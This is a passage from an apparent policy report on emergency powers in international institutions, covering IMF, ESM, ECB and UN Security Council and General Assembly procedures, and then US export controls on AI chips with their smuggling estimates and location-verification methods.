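The Board approved the loan eight days after the team arrived and less than a day after receiving the staff report. The loan was SDR 15.5 billion (about $21 billion), or 1,939 per cent of Korea's quota (IMF 1997). Korea could draw $5.56 billion immediately, $3.58 billion on 18 December and about $2 billion on 8 January, but the later payments depended on reviews. The instalments gave the Board back some of the control it had given up by acting quickly, because the first review came within two weeks and the Board could withhold the next payment.

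The World Bank offered up to $10 billion more and the Asian Development Bank up to $4 billion. A group of governments also promised to consider lending over $20 billion if necessary. On 17 December, the IMF (1997) announced a new facility for countries that suddenly lose the confidence of markets. The facility charged higher interest and expected repayment within about a year and a half, to encourage borrowers to return the money early.

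The IMF later used the emergency procedure for Turkey in 2001, for several countries including Hungary, Iceland, Pakistan and Ukraine in 2008, and for Greece, Ireland and Portugal in the euro crisis. During the 2008 crisis, Managing Director Dominique Strauss-Kahn told IMF Survey, the organisation's magazine, that the staff had two weeks at most to agree a programme. The Board approved a €30 billion loan to Greece on 9 May 2010, one week after the government and the staff reached agreement.

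### How much the Board decides

After Argentina's crisis of 2000–01, the IMF set extra rules for loans above the normal limits, to involve the Executive Board earlier. Kincaid (2024), in *Strengthened Decision-Making Procedures Under Exceptional Access Policies*, a study for the IMF's evaluation office, examined how these rules worked between 2002 and 2022. Directors received a short note, on average, about two and a half days before the first informal meeting on a loan. In nearly half of cases they had a day or less, which left little time to consult their governments. The staff's paper for management was typically three times as long as the note, and about a third of the notes on ordinary-rate loans left out the proposed amount even though management had it.

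Further consultation was less consistent. Under the rules, the Board was expected to hold more meetings during negotiations, but its calendar showed them in only about a fifth of cases. Management was also supposed to consult directors before announcing the size of a loan. Kincaid found such meetings in less than a third of cases, typically on the same day as the announcement, though the calendar may omit some informal contacts. The Board very rarely rejects a loan at the final vote, because a refusal would damage both the IMF's credibility and the country's plans. The vote therefore gives the Board little control if the IMF has already committed itself in public.

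In 2020 the IMF faced many small crises at the same time. Most countries turned to its two rapid lending instruments, which pay out a modest loan at once without a full programme. Under the IMF's *Streamlining Procedures for Board Consideration of the Fund's Emergency Financing*, the Board may activate faster procedures for three months if the Managing Director finds, informed by the WHO's assessment, that a life-threatening global pandemic is severely disrupting members' economies. IMF staff proposed giving directors four business days to read each request, more than the two or three days under the Emergency Financing Mechanism. The extra time was probably sensible, since the Board cannot hold back a later instalment when a loan is paid all at once.

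The Kyrgyz Republic received the first of these pandemic loans, about $121 million, on 26 March 2020, 15 days after the WHO first described COVID-19 as a pandemic. By the end of the year, the IMF had approved financing of all kinds for more than 80 countries. It approved a rapid loan of $1.4 billion to Ukraine on 9 March 2022, 13 days after Russia's full-scale invasion began. These loans came with few policy conditions, but the IMF had less control over how borrowers spent the money and often relied on their promises to publish contracts and audits afterwards.

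### An emergency vote in place of unanimity

The euro area's rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), can lend up to €500 billion. Its Board of Governors is a small plenary made up of the finance ministers of all 21 members. The treaty that set up the ESM (2012) normally requires "mutual agreement" for a loan, which means any minister can block it by voting against it, but not by abstaining.

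Article 4(4) replaces this rule in an emergency. The European Commission and the European Central Bank (ECB) must both conclude that failing to decide urgently would threaten the economic and financial sustainability of the euro area. A loan then needs 85 per cent of the votes cast, weighted by each state's share of the capital. Germany, France and Italy each hold more than 15 per cent and therefore keep their veto. The other 18 members lose theirs and can block a loan only if enough of them vote no together. The Commission and the ECB determine whether there is an emergency and the ministers decide on the loan, so the two powers are separate, as they were in the Roman dictatorship.

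The treaty gives outvoted states some protection. The emergency vote covers only the loan, its conditions and the mandate to negotiate them. Raising the ESM's total capital still needs unanimity, so no majority can increase the maximum sum a state may owe. Whenever the ministers use the emergency vote, the ESM must also move money into a separate emergency reserve fund to cover possible losses from the loan. The ministers can dissolve that fund only by mutual agreement, so the states that opposed the loan have a say in the decision.

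The loss of the veto led to a constitutional case in Estonia, which holds about 0.2 per cent of the votes. *Constitutionality of the European Stability Mechanism in Estonia* traces the dispute over whether parliament could still control the budget if other states could commit Estonian money. In July 2012 the Supreme Court narrowly upheld the treaty. It accepted that the treaty limited parliament's powers but found the limit proportionate to the aim of financial stability.

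The ESM does not appear to have used the emergency vote, but the rule may matter even when unused. When Finland was reluctant to support a third loan to Greece in July 2015, other governments could have gone ahead without Finland's support, though it eventually agreed.

### Cyprus and Greece: four days and a frozen ceiling

A bank that runs out of cash may need help within hours, before ministers can agree on a rescue. National central banks in the euro area can provide emergency liquidity assistance, a loan at their own risk to a bank that is solvent but short of cash. Under the ECB's *Agreement on emergency liquidity assistance* (2024), they do not need prior approval. The ECB's Governing Council, made up of the governors of the national central banks and six other officials, can prohibit the loan only with two thirds of the votes.

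How closely the ECB watches depends on the size of the loan:

- For every loan, the national central bank must send the ECB the details within two business days afterwards.
- Above €500 million, it must inform the ECB's Executive Board, the six officials who run the bank day to day, before lending.
- Above €2 billion, the Executive Board considers whether the loan could interfere with monetary policy and, if so, asks the Governing Council to take a position. The national central bank may lend unless the Council prohibits the loan within 24 hours of the notification. In very urgent cases, it may lend overnight while the Council decides.

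Assistance can continue beyond 12 months only if the Governing Council does not object. In a longer crisis, a national central bank can also ask the Council in advance not to object to loans up to a ceiling for a short period. This saves time, but the bank must ask again whenever the period ends or it needs to lend above the ceiling, and each request gives the Council another chance to set terms.

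Laiki Bank, one of the largest banks in Cyprus, had relied on emergency loans since October 2011, according to the Central Bank of Cyprus' *Rescue Programme for Laiki Bank* (2013). On 16 March 2013, euro area ministers offered Cyprus a rescue loan of up to €10 billion on condition that it taxed bank deposits, including small ones. Three days later, parliament rejected the tax by 36 votes to none, with 19 abstentions.

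On 21 March the ECB's *Governing Council decision on Emergency Liquidity Assistance requested by the Central Bank* (2013) kept the emergency loans at their current level until 25 March. After that, the Council would consider them only if an EU and IMF programme ensured that the banks were solvent. Talks on Russian aid failed the same day (European Sources Online, *Governing Council decision on Emergency Liquidity Assistance requested by the Central Bank*, 2013). On 22 March parliament passed a law that allowed the authorities to break up failing banks. Early on 25 March the government reached a deal that closed Laiki and spared deposits below €100,000 but imposed heavy losses on larger depositors at Laiki and the Bank of Cyprus. Parliament did not vote on the losses because the new law already covered these steps.

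The ECB denied that it had been in charge. In its *Statement on New York Times articles* (2014), published after the newspaper had reported on the Governing Council's internal debates, it wrote that it "neither provides nor approves" such assistance and had relied on the Cypriot central bank's view that Laiki was solvent. This describes the rules correctly. The Council had 23 members in 2013, so opponents needed 16 votes to stop the loans if everyone voted. But Reuters' *How ECB's Emergency Liquidity Assistance works* described the Council as approving a maximum amount for each bank, and the government in Nicosia could hardly ignore a public deadline. The Council had also allowed the loans for 17 months before demanding a solution in four days, so it is open to criticism both for waiting too long and for acting too suddenly.

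In Greece, the Governing Council froze the ceiling on emergency loans instead of threatening to end them. By June 2015, Greek banks depended on about €89 billion of emergency liquidity assistance (ELA). After negotiations with the creditors broke down, Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras called a referendum on their terms. On 28 June the ECB's *ELA to Greek banks maintained at its current level* (2015) announced that the ceiling would stay at its 26 June level. Depositors were withdrawing cash so quickly that the banks would soon run out without a higher ceiling. That evening the government closed the banks and limited withdrawals from cash machines to €60 a day.

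On 5 July 2015, 61 per cent of Greek voters rejected the creditors' terms. *ELA to Greek banks maintained* (ECB, 2015) reports that the ECB's Governing Council kept the ceiling on emergency liquidity assistance (ELA) unchanged the next day and adjusted the discounts on the banks' collateral. On 13 July Prime Minister Tsipras accepted a programme at least as strict as the one that voters had rejected. The Council raised the ceiling three days later, and the banks reopened on 20 July.

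The Council could reply that depositors had started the run and that it had chosen a middle course. Its members disagreed over whether even this was too generous. Reuters' *Buba Chief voted no to ECB funds for Greek banks* (2015) cites a German newspaper's report that Jens Weidmann, head of Germany's central bank, voted against keeping the loans at their existing level, while a large majority supported it. EU law also forbids central banks to finance governments, and Greek banks held a good deal of government debt. Even so, an unelected council had to decide how long a government could negotiate with its banks open, and in both countries the government gave way. Although the blocking rule protected central banks when the Council was hesitant, it could not protect governments when most members agreed.

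The 2024 agreement leaves less to judgment. A bank counts as solvent if it meets four minimum capital ratios or has a credible prospect of meeting them again, normally within 24 weeks. This test would have made it harder to leave the question of Laiki's solvency open for so long, though someone must still value the bank's assets.

### Treasury consent in the United States

The US Federal Reserve has a comparable power under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which lets it lend beyond the banks it normally serves in "unusual and exigent circumstances". At least five of the seven members of its Board of Governors must normally agree. In September 2008 the Fed used this power to lend up to $85 billion to the insurance company AIG. Congress tightened the rules in 2010. The Fed can no longer design a programme to rescue a single company, and it needs the Treasury Secretary's prior approval.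 It must also report to congressional committees within seven days and then every 30 days.

Requiring Treasury approval involves an official who answers to an elected president, a check that the ECB lacks when it decides on emergency loans. This check proved effective in November 2020, when Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin refused to extend several pandemic lending programmes beyond the end of the year. The Fed said publicly that it would have preferred to keep them all. But the rule also lets a government withdraw support for reasons of its own, in this case a few weeks after the president had lost an election.

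### Policy made in a hurry

Critics object that emergency lending settles questions in days that a parliament would normally debate for months. In Korea the programme opened the stock market to foreign owners, made it easier to dismiss workers after mergers and set a deadline for planning the end of restrictive import licences. Fischer acknowledged that it required "a quantum leap" in policies that the government had planned to introduce gradually over several years. Two weeks before the presidential election, Camdessus obtained assurances from the three candidates that they would carry out the programme. These assurances protected the loan but left voters unable to choose a candidate who rejected its terms.

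Indonesia's experience shows that haste can be self-defeating. In January 1998, President Suharto asked for a draft agreement by the next day, and IMF staff wrote 25 pages overnight. The draft's requirements included dismantling the marketing boards for cloves and vanilla by 1 February. The IMF's official history calls this an unusual degree of micromanagement, but adds that Indonesian economic officials had wanted the measure.

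Suharto signed the agreement on 15 January while Camdessus stood beside him with folded arms, and newspapers around the world presented the photograph as a sign that the IMF was dictating terms. Suharto soon told his cabinet that it need not carry out the programme in full. The agreement never reached the IMF's Executive Board, which had been due to consider a further $3 billion in March. A new version in April contained 114 structural commitments.

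The IMF replies that delay would have done more harm. When a reporter suggested that high interest rates were forcing Korea into recession, Fischer answered that the slowdown had causes that predated the programme and that the recession would have been much deeper without the loan. The later figures support both sides. The IMF had expected growth of 2.5 to 3 per cent in 1998, but output fell by about 5 per cent. It then grew by more than 10 per cent in 1999, and Korea repaid the loan in August 2001, well ahead of schedule.

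After the vote, the IMF's first payment to Korea stopped the outflow of money only briefly. Pressure eased only after 24 December, when the government had strengthened its programme, foreign banks were extending their loans and the IMF promised to pay out faster. The immediate danger seems to have depended much more on cash and creditors' willingness to wait than on labour law or import licences. The IMF could have paid the first instalment in early December on condition that Korea dealt with its banks and interest rates, and left the remaining reforms for the new president and parliament to take up before the later reviews.

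## How the wider membership takes control back

The IMF's Executive Board could reconsider its loan to Korea within two weeks because it paid the money in instalments. States outside a council rarely get such a chance. The tools they do have differ mainly in when they take effect:

| When | Tool | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before action | Elections to the council | They come at fixed dates and may not cover every seat |
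| Before action | The council's mandate | Its drafters have to foresee the crisis |
| Before action | The budget | Governments carry out many measures at their own expense |
| During action | Reports to the plenary | The council decides how much to tell |
| During action | Consultation of affected states | The council need not take their advice |
| After action or deadlock | Substitution, in which the plenary takes up the matter itself | The plenary may only be able to recommend |
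| After action or deadlock | Debate in the plenary | No decision has to follow |
| After action | Court review | It can take years |

### Control before and during a crisis

Elections give members the most control when the plenary fills every seat. The OPCW's plenary elects all 41 members of the Executive Council for two-year terms, and in November 2023 Russia failed to win re-election for the first time. The UN General Assembly, by contrast, does not elect the Security Council's five permanent members.

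A mandate restricts a council without any further vote, whereas a budget needs regular approval. The IMF's Board, for example, may suspend only the provisions on a set list. Under Article 17 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly approves the UN's budget and divides the cost among the members, so in principle it could refuse to pay for a peacekeeping mission. It can't block sanctions this way, because national customs offices and banks enforce them.

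Once a crisis has begun, members depend on information. The UN Charter requires the Security Council to send the General Assembly annual reports and, when necessary, special ones. Article 50 also entitles a state to consult the Council if it faces special economic problems because of sanctions on another country. After the 1990 embargo on Iraq, 21 states did so, including Jordan, which relied heavily on Iraqi trade. The sanctions committee appealed to other governments to help these states, but they had no obligation to do so.

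Article 12 of the UN Charter forbids the General Assembly to make recommendations on a dispute while the Security Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks for them. Members have largely stopped observing this limit. Gaston notes in *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session* (2026) that the two organs now handle the same crises in parallel and that the International Court of Justice has accepted the practice.

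### Uniting for Peace

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Security Council could recommend military help only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings over who should represent China. The Soviet delegate returned in August and began to veto further action. As Hailbronner (2025), in *Arguments from Failure in International Law*, recounts, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson and others then turned to the General Assembly. On 3 November 1950 it adopted a new procedure by 52 votes to 5. Under UN General Assembly's *Uniting for peace* (1950), it works as follows:

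1. There must appear to be a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and the Council must have failed in its primary responsibility because the permanent members disagree.
2. Either the Council or a majority of UN members requests an emergency special session. In the Council this is a procedural question, so no permanent member can veto the request.
3. If the Assembly is not already sitting, it meets within 24 hours of the request, and members get at least 12 hours' notice. It skips its committees and takes up the matter in plenary at once.
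4. The Assembly can recommend collective measures. For a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, these can include armed force.

No state has to follow the recommendation. United Nations University's *Uniting for Peace* (2024) stresses that the Assembly gained a faster procedure and no new powers. The resolution also asked governments to keep troops ready for UN service, but they never built up a force of this kind. Members have used the procedure for 11 emergency special sessions and, in 1971, for a debate in a regular session:

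| Year | Subject | Requested by | What the Assembly did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Suez crisis | Council | Called for withdrawal and created the first UN peacekeeping force |
| 1956 | Hungary | Council | Condemned the Soviet intervention and asked for an investigation |
| 1958 | Lebanon and Jordan | Council | Asked the Secretary-General to help foreign troops leave |
| 1960 | Congo | Council | Confirmed the mandate of the UN force there |
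| 1967 | Six-Day War | Members | Called on Israel not to change the status of Jerusalem |
| 1971 | War over East Pakistan | Council | Recommended a ceasefire |
| 1980 | Afghanistan | Council | Called for foreign troops to withdraw |
| 1980–82 | Palestine | Members | Called for Israel to withdraw |
| 1981 | Namibia | Members | Called for sanctions on South Africa |
| 1982 | Golan Heights | Council | Called on states to cut ties with Israel |
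| Since 1997 | East Jerusalem and the occupied Palestinian territory | Members | Asked for a court opinion on Israel's wall, among other steps |
| Since 2022 | Ukraine | Council | Demanded that Russia withdraw |

The first two sessions overlapped and had very different results. On 30 October 1956 France and the United Kingdom vetoed a call for Israel to withdraw from Egypt, but they could not stop the Council from sending the matter to the Assembly the next day. The Assembly called for a ceasefire on 2 November and created a peacekeeping force on 5 November. The force's first troops reached Egypt ten days later, and the French and British forces had left by Christmas. The United States had pressed both governments hard and refused to support the pound until Britain agreed to go. On 4 November the Assembly also took up the Soviet attack on Budapest and demanded that Soviet troops leave, but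 no state was willing to put comparable pressure on the Soviet Union, and its troops stayed.

The UN force in Egypt needed the host's consent because the General Assembly cannot impose a force on a state. Egypt withdrew its consent in May 1967, the Secretary-General pulled the troops out, and the Six-Day War began within three weeks. Hailbronner finds that the Assembly has used the Uniting for Peace resolution to recommend military action only in Korea.

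A recommendation can still be useful to states that already want to act. In November 2022 the Assembly recommended a register of war damage in Ukraine, and a group of mostly European states set one up the following year. Since 1980 members have also kept sessions open and resumed them on request, without waiting for another veto. They resumed the session on Ukraine in December 2025 and February 2026, when the Assembly again called for a ceasefire. Russia has ignored these demands, as it ignored the first one in March 2022, which passed by 141 votes to 5.

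### When has a council failed?

Uniting for Peace rests on what Hailbronner calls an argument from failure. If one organ fails to do its job, another organ in the same organisation may use powers it would not normally have. Supporters point to the promise of prompt and effective action in Article 24 of the Charter.

Failure by the Council is hard to distinguish from disagreement among its members. The Charter provides for the veto, and under Articles 41 and 42 the Council "may" act, so a permanent member that blocks a resolution breaks no obvious rule. That member may also be right that action would make matters worse. Hailbronner suggests signs of real failure such as a referral by the Council itself, a veto by a single member and a large majority in the Assembly. By this test, the Gaza draft of June 2025 is a strong case of failure, because the United States alone opposed it and the Assembly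 then adopted a similar text by 149 votes to 12. The April 2026 draft on the Strait of Hormuz is a weaker case, because it drew two vetoes and two abstentions.

Hailbronner accepts such arguments only where several organs share responsibility for a broad common project. The UN qualifies, but many organisations with a narrower task do not. Their members would have a firmer legal basis for taking back control if the founding treaty stated when the plenary may take over.

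The International Court of Justice examined the division of powers in *Certain Expenses* (1962). The Assembly had divided the costs of the peacekeeping forces in Egypt and the Congo among all members. France and the Soviet Union were among those that refused to pay, and the Soviet Union argued that only the Security Council could set up such forces. The Assembly asked the Court whether the costs counted as expenses of the organisation, which members must share.

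The Court held by nine votes to five that they did, because the Council's responsibility for peace is primary but not exclusive. Article 11 requires the Assembly to refer any question that needs "action" to the Council, but the Court read "action" to mean coercive action. The Assembly could therefore organise a force that operated with the consent of the states concerned. Gaston adds that the Court said some of the Assembly's decisions have "dispositive force and effect", so the Assembly can do more than discuss and advise.

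The opinion did more to settle the law than to end the dispute. Under Article 19, a member two years behind with its payments loses its vote in the Assembly, and by 1964 the Soviet Union was that far behind. To avoid a confrontation, the Assembly held almost its entire 1964–65 session without voting. In August 1965 the United States stopped insisting on the penalty. Control of the budget was hard to use against a power prepared to disrupt the whole organisation.

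### A debate after every veto

The General Assembly can meet under Uniting for Peace only if somebody requests a session. On 26 April 2022, on Liechtenstein's initiative, the Assembly removed that step for debates on vetoes by adopting a standing mandate for them, Resolution 76/262. Its president must now convene a formal meeting within ten working days of any veto, unless an emergency special session takes up the same situation. The state that cast the veto may speak first. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States were among its sponsors.

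United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024), which its publisher updated in August 2026, lists 20 occasions on which permanent members had cast vetoes since then. The Assembly held 14 debates and dealt with the other six cases in emergency special sessions. The debates took place between eight and 18 days after the veto, typically after 13. None of them led to a resolution. The cases from 2025 and 2026 are these:

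| Veto | Response of the Assembly | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2025, Russia, amendments on Ukraine | Debate on 6 March | No resolution |
| 4 June 2025, United States, Gaza | Emergency session on 12 June, resolution adopted by 149–12–19 | The United States vetoed another ceasefire text in September |
| 18 September 2025, United States, Gaza | Debate on 1 October | No resolution; a ceasefire began on 10 October after talks led by the United States |
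| 7 April 2026, China and Russia, Strait of Hormuz | Debate on 16 April | No resolution; both vetoed the panel on Iran sanctions in September |

These cases show no sign that a debate changed a permanent member's vote. The Gaza case is the clearest test because the United States faced the same question twice within four months, and 149 states voted against its position in between. Nobody can count the vetoes that governments considered but did not cast. But Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) finds that permanent members vetoed seven drafts in 2024, more than in any year since 1986. Several wars were dividing them at the time, so the figure does not show that the debates made vetoes more common.

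The ten working days allowed for the General Assembly to debate a veto can also be too long. On 8 July 2022 Russia vetoed a one-year extension of aid deliveries into Syria. The Security Council agreed on a six-month extension four days later, so the question was already settled when the Assembly held its debate on 21 July.

At the Assembly's 2025 discussion of the veto, many delegates welcomed the additional scrutiny the debates bring and the stronger voice they give states outside the Council, according to UN Press' *General Assembly Delegates Demand Overhaul of Security Council Veto*. In 2024, however, Russia's deputy ambassador called the veto the cornerstone of the UN and dismissed the resolution as self-promotion, according to UN News' *General Assembly debates Security Council’s rising veto use* (2024).

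Gaston puts part of the blame on the Assembly. During the debate on Hormuz, its president, Annalena Baerbock, urged members to propose resolutions of their own. The official summary listed steps the Assembly had often taken before, such as asking the Secretary-General to mediate, but no resolution followed. The rule also does not cover drafts that sponsors drop because they expect a veto. The Council passed no resolution on most of the other major crises of 2025–26, and the Assembly did not step in.

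### Court review after a fast decision

At the San Francisco conference in 1945, Belgium proposed that a state in a dispute before the Security Council could ask the world court whether a decision infringed its essential rights. If the court agreed, the Council would have to reconsider or pass the matter to the Assembly. The great powers spoke against the proposal and the conference rejected it, according to Wolfrum's *Judicial Control of Security Council Decisions*. Opponents feared it would weaken the security system and give an aggressor more time.

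The UN's terrorism list shows that review need not cause such a delay. In October 2001 the Security Council's committee on al-Qaeda and the Taliban listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, without giving him a hearing or the evidence against him. The EU froze his assets two days later. Kadi sued in Luxembourg and lost in 2005, when the judges held that they had little power to review a measure the Council had required.

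The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, reversed this in September 2008. It ruled only on the EU regulation that carried out the Council's resolution, not on the resolution itself. Wolfrum calls this indirect control. The judges found that the EU had violated Kadi's right to defend himself and his right to property. They accepted that the authorities could not warn a suspect in advance, because he would move the money, but required them to give reasons afterwards and allow a real challenge. They also kept the freeze in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. The EU sent Kadi a short summary of reasons and listed him again. He won a second case in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in July 2013.

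The Security Council responded by creating an independent Ombudsperson in December 2009. A listed person can petition the Ombudsperson, who gathers information from governments for about four months. The Ombudsperson then discusses the case with the petitioner for about two more months and reports to the committee. The committee removed Kadi from its list in October 2012 after such a review.

Neither the judgments nor the Ombudsperson delayed any new listing, because the freeze still comes before any review. Kadi lived under it for 11 years. The Ombudsperson also covers only the list on al-Qaeda and Islamic State, and governments have no comparable procedure. The International Court of Justice has avoided direct review of the Council's resolutions, and Wolfrum knew of no case brought by a state objecting to its duty to carry out sanctions.

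### Why some emergency powers last

The list was one of several emergency powers that outlived the crisis an organisation had claimed them for. According to Kreuder-Sonnen, an organ can expand its authority in a crisis by taking over the work of other organs, as when the Security Council began to make general law, or by overriding the rights of states or individuals. In both cases it appeals to necessity. Those who gain from the change then try to make it permanent, which Kreuder-Sonnen calls a ratchet, while those who lose press for a rollback.

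Emergency powers are more likely to last than to be withdrawn. International bodies rarely claim such powers against the wishes of their strongest members, and these members can later block a repeal. International law also changes through practice, so a breach that few states oppose can become a precedent, and courts hesitate to strike down measures while a crisis lasts. But the powers do not always last. Whichever side argues more credibly about proportionality tends to win, and supporters of a power gain credibility if it seems to have worked. Kreuder-Sonnen's essay for E-International Relations extends this explanation from the two Security Council cases to the WHO and the EU.

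| Emergency power | Outcome | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council makes general law, 2001 | Became normal, with further resolutions in 2004, 2014 and 2017 | Continuing fear of terrorism; the duties fell on states |
| Security Council lists terror suspects, expanded after 2001 | Contained by better procedures | Fear had faded; individuals had no remedy |
| WHO issues travel warnings over SARS, 2003 | Became a legal power in 2005 | The outbreak ended within months |
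| WHO declares a swine flu pandemic, 2009 | Led to new restrictions on the WHO | The disease was milder than feared |
| EU institutions and the IMF set conditions for euro area loans, from 2010 | Largely became normal | Creditor states wanted it; the court approved |

During the SARS outbreak, the WHO advised travellers to avoid ten areas in Canada, China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. The disease killed 774 people, but human-to-human transmission stopped within months, and the secretariat could present its intervention as a model. The euro crisis loans had opponents on the right in creditor countries and on the left in debtor countries, but they wanted different things. Thomas Pringle, an Irish member of parliament, challenged the European Stability Mechanism, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in November 2012. Governments had already agreed on a treaty amendment to strengthen its legal basis.

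Kreuder-Sonnen acknowledges that the 2019 study chose organisations that had used emergency powers, so it cannot show when such powers arise or how often they last. The appeal to credibility is also hard to test, because an argument tends to look convincing once its side has won. Some of the cases can be read differently. After Kadi won, European governments faced a court ruling that conflicted with their duties under the UN Charter, and this conflict may have influenced the Council more than any debate about proportionality. The WHO's members all agreed to the new rules and added limits to them, so they were delegating the power openly. The study describes the lenders' control over Greek legislation as continuing, but that control came from a loan programme that had ended in August 2018.

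### Majorities that rise with each renewal

Bruce Ackerman, an American constitutional lawyer, proposed a remedy for permanent emergencies in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). A government could act alone for a week or two, after which it would need parliament's approval. That approval would last about two months, and each further renewal would require a larger majority, up to 80 per cent. South Africa's constitution already has a simpler version, which requires an ordinary majority for the first extension and 60 per cent for later ones.

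Ackerman had national parliaments in mind, but the arithmetic is easy to transfer. The table counts absent members as opponents:

| Vote | Majority | Votes in a council of 41 | Votes in a plenary of 193 | Smallest blocking minority in the plenary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First renewal | More than half | 21 | 97 | 97 |
| Second renewal | 60 per cent | 25 | 116 | 78 |
| Third renewal | 70 per cent | 29 | 136 | 58 |
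| Every later renewal | 80 per cent | 33 | 155 | 39 |

Under Ackerman's plan, the Assembly's votes on Ukraine in March 2022, with 141 in favour, and on Gaza in June 2025, with 149, would both have been enough for the third renewal but not the fourth, so a measure with the same support would have ended a little over six months after it began. The IMF already requires rising majorities to act against members that break their obligations, but each vote there authorises a harsher penalty, while Ackerman's plan raises the majority needed to keep the same measure in force.

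The proposal assumes that emergencies are short. If a threat lasts for years, 39 states could end a measure that is still necessary, perhaps in exchange for an unrelated favour. Ackerman answers that lasting problems belong in ordinary legislation, but an international organisation may have no quick way to pass any. A government or council could also let a measure lapse and declare a new emergency the next day, unless the rules forbid a new declaration on the same facts. If Kreuder-Sonnen is right about who benefits from lasting powers, the states that would have to consent to such a rule have the least reason to accept it.

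In 2004 David Cole, an American civil liberties lawyer, raised a different objection to Ackerman's proposal, which would have allowed the government to detain suspects for a limited time without the usual evidence. Cole argued that a large majority does not make it right to lock up innocent people. A state without allies faces a similar risk, because an 80 per cent majority is easier to find and hold together against it than against a state with many allies, whether or not the accusation is true.

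## How chip diversion is handled today

None of these safeguards exists for AI chips, because no international organ decides what to do when somebody diverts them. The nearest equivalent is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states agree on lists of sensitive goods that each should control. It works by consensus, holds one plenary a year and leaves every export licensing decision to national governments. Its members include Russia but not China, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. In November 2026 the United States described the last five as unusually risky destinations for advanced chips.

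In practice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the US Department of Commerce decides how to handle chip diversion. Nvidia and other American companies design most advanced AI chips, although factories in Taiwan make them. The United States claims legal authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a server maker in Taiwan may need permission from BIS to sell to a customer in Malaysia. Foreign buyers therefore depend on a bureau in which their governments have no vote.

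### Letters, denial orders and the Entity List

BIS can act quickly against a buyer in three ways, and it does not have to hear the buyer first.

The simplest tool available to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is a letter informing an exporter that certain sales now need a licence. A deputy assistant secretary or a designee signs it. BIS can also give the order orally if it sends the letter within two working days. The order binds only the company that receives it, and others may not know it exists. On 26 August 2022, BIS used this method to stop unlicensed sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China. The public found out five days later, when Nvidia told its investors.

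A temporary denial order cuts one person or company off from all goods under US export rules for up to 180 days. The assistant secretary for export enforcement signs it after BIS staff show that the order is necessary to prevent an imminent violation. The target can appeal at any time. An administrative law judge then has ten working days to recommend a decision, and the under secretary who heads BIS has five more to make it. BIS can renew orders, and has repeatedly renewed those it issued against Russian airlines in April 2022.

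The Entity List names foreign companies and organisations that need a licence to receive US goods. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), an End-User Review Committee decides who goes on it. The Commerce Department chairs the committee, and the other members are the departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury. To list a company, the committee must have reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company has acted against US security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee does not need proof of a breach, and neither does the IAEA Board when it reports a state whose material it cannot verify.

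| Tool | Who decides | Trigger | How long it lasts | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to an exporter | One deputy assistant secretary | Unacceptable risk of a forbidden use or diversion | Usually no end date | BIS |
| Temporary denial order | One assistant secretary | Imminent violation | Up to 180 days, renewable | BIS, or the under secretary on appeal |
| Entity List | Committee of four or five departments, by majority | Past involvement or significant risk | No end date | The same committee, by unanimous vote |

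It takes the votes of three of the five departments to add a company to the Entity List, but any one of them can block its removal. This gives each department the kind of reverse veto that the permanent members of the Security Council had over the embargo on Iraq. An outdated listing harms the company and, indirectly, the country that hosts it. A listed company may petition the committee, but the committee does not have to hold a hearing.

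### Smuggling estimates and location checks

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Together, these chips had about as much computing power as one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The estimate implies an average of more than 600 chips a day, so even a short delay in stopping a large smuggling network can matter.

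The estimate is very uncertain. US indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum for the total. Researchers at two other organisations, Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security, have used such cases to model the total. Feldgoise points out that the result depends on the share of smuggling that goes undetected, and that nobody knows whether this is 50 or 90 per cent. The true total would be twice the detected amount if the share is 50 per cent, and ten times if it is 90 per cent.

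BIS finds diversion through trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' admissions of violations and visits to buyers abroad. According to Feldgoise, this is hard because the chips are made outside the United States, where American police cannot seize them, and often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user.

Members of Congress have therefore proposed a Chip Security Act that would require exporters to verify where their chips are. The CSET researchers compared five kinds of check: physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and one form of geolocation, based on signal times, met all four criteria.

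In that method, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the response takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and must make a round trip, so each millisecond of response time corresponds to at most 100 kilometres of distance. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds is less than 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in China. Delays can make a chip seem farther away but never closer, so a slow response is harder to interpret, because the chip may have moved or the network may have been busy.

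The researchers simulated more than ten million scenarios, and physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any of them. Feldgoise nevertheless thinks signal timing has serious limitations and recommends inspections as a supplement. A failed timing check, or no response, gives investigators a lead but does not show where the chip went. Someone has to visit the place where it should be, usually with help from the local police. Timing checks also do not stop a Chinese company from using a chip over the internet while it stays in an approved data centre in Malaysia. They would raise smugglers' costs, but Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling this would deter.

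### Eighteen months over one firm

Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, grew out of the Chinese games company 7Road and has bought Nvidia chips since 2023. In October 2025, The New York Times put Megaspeed's purchases at about $2 billion. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia shipments to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. The two figures measure different things, and no court has tested either. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

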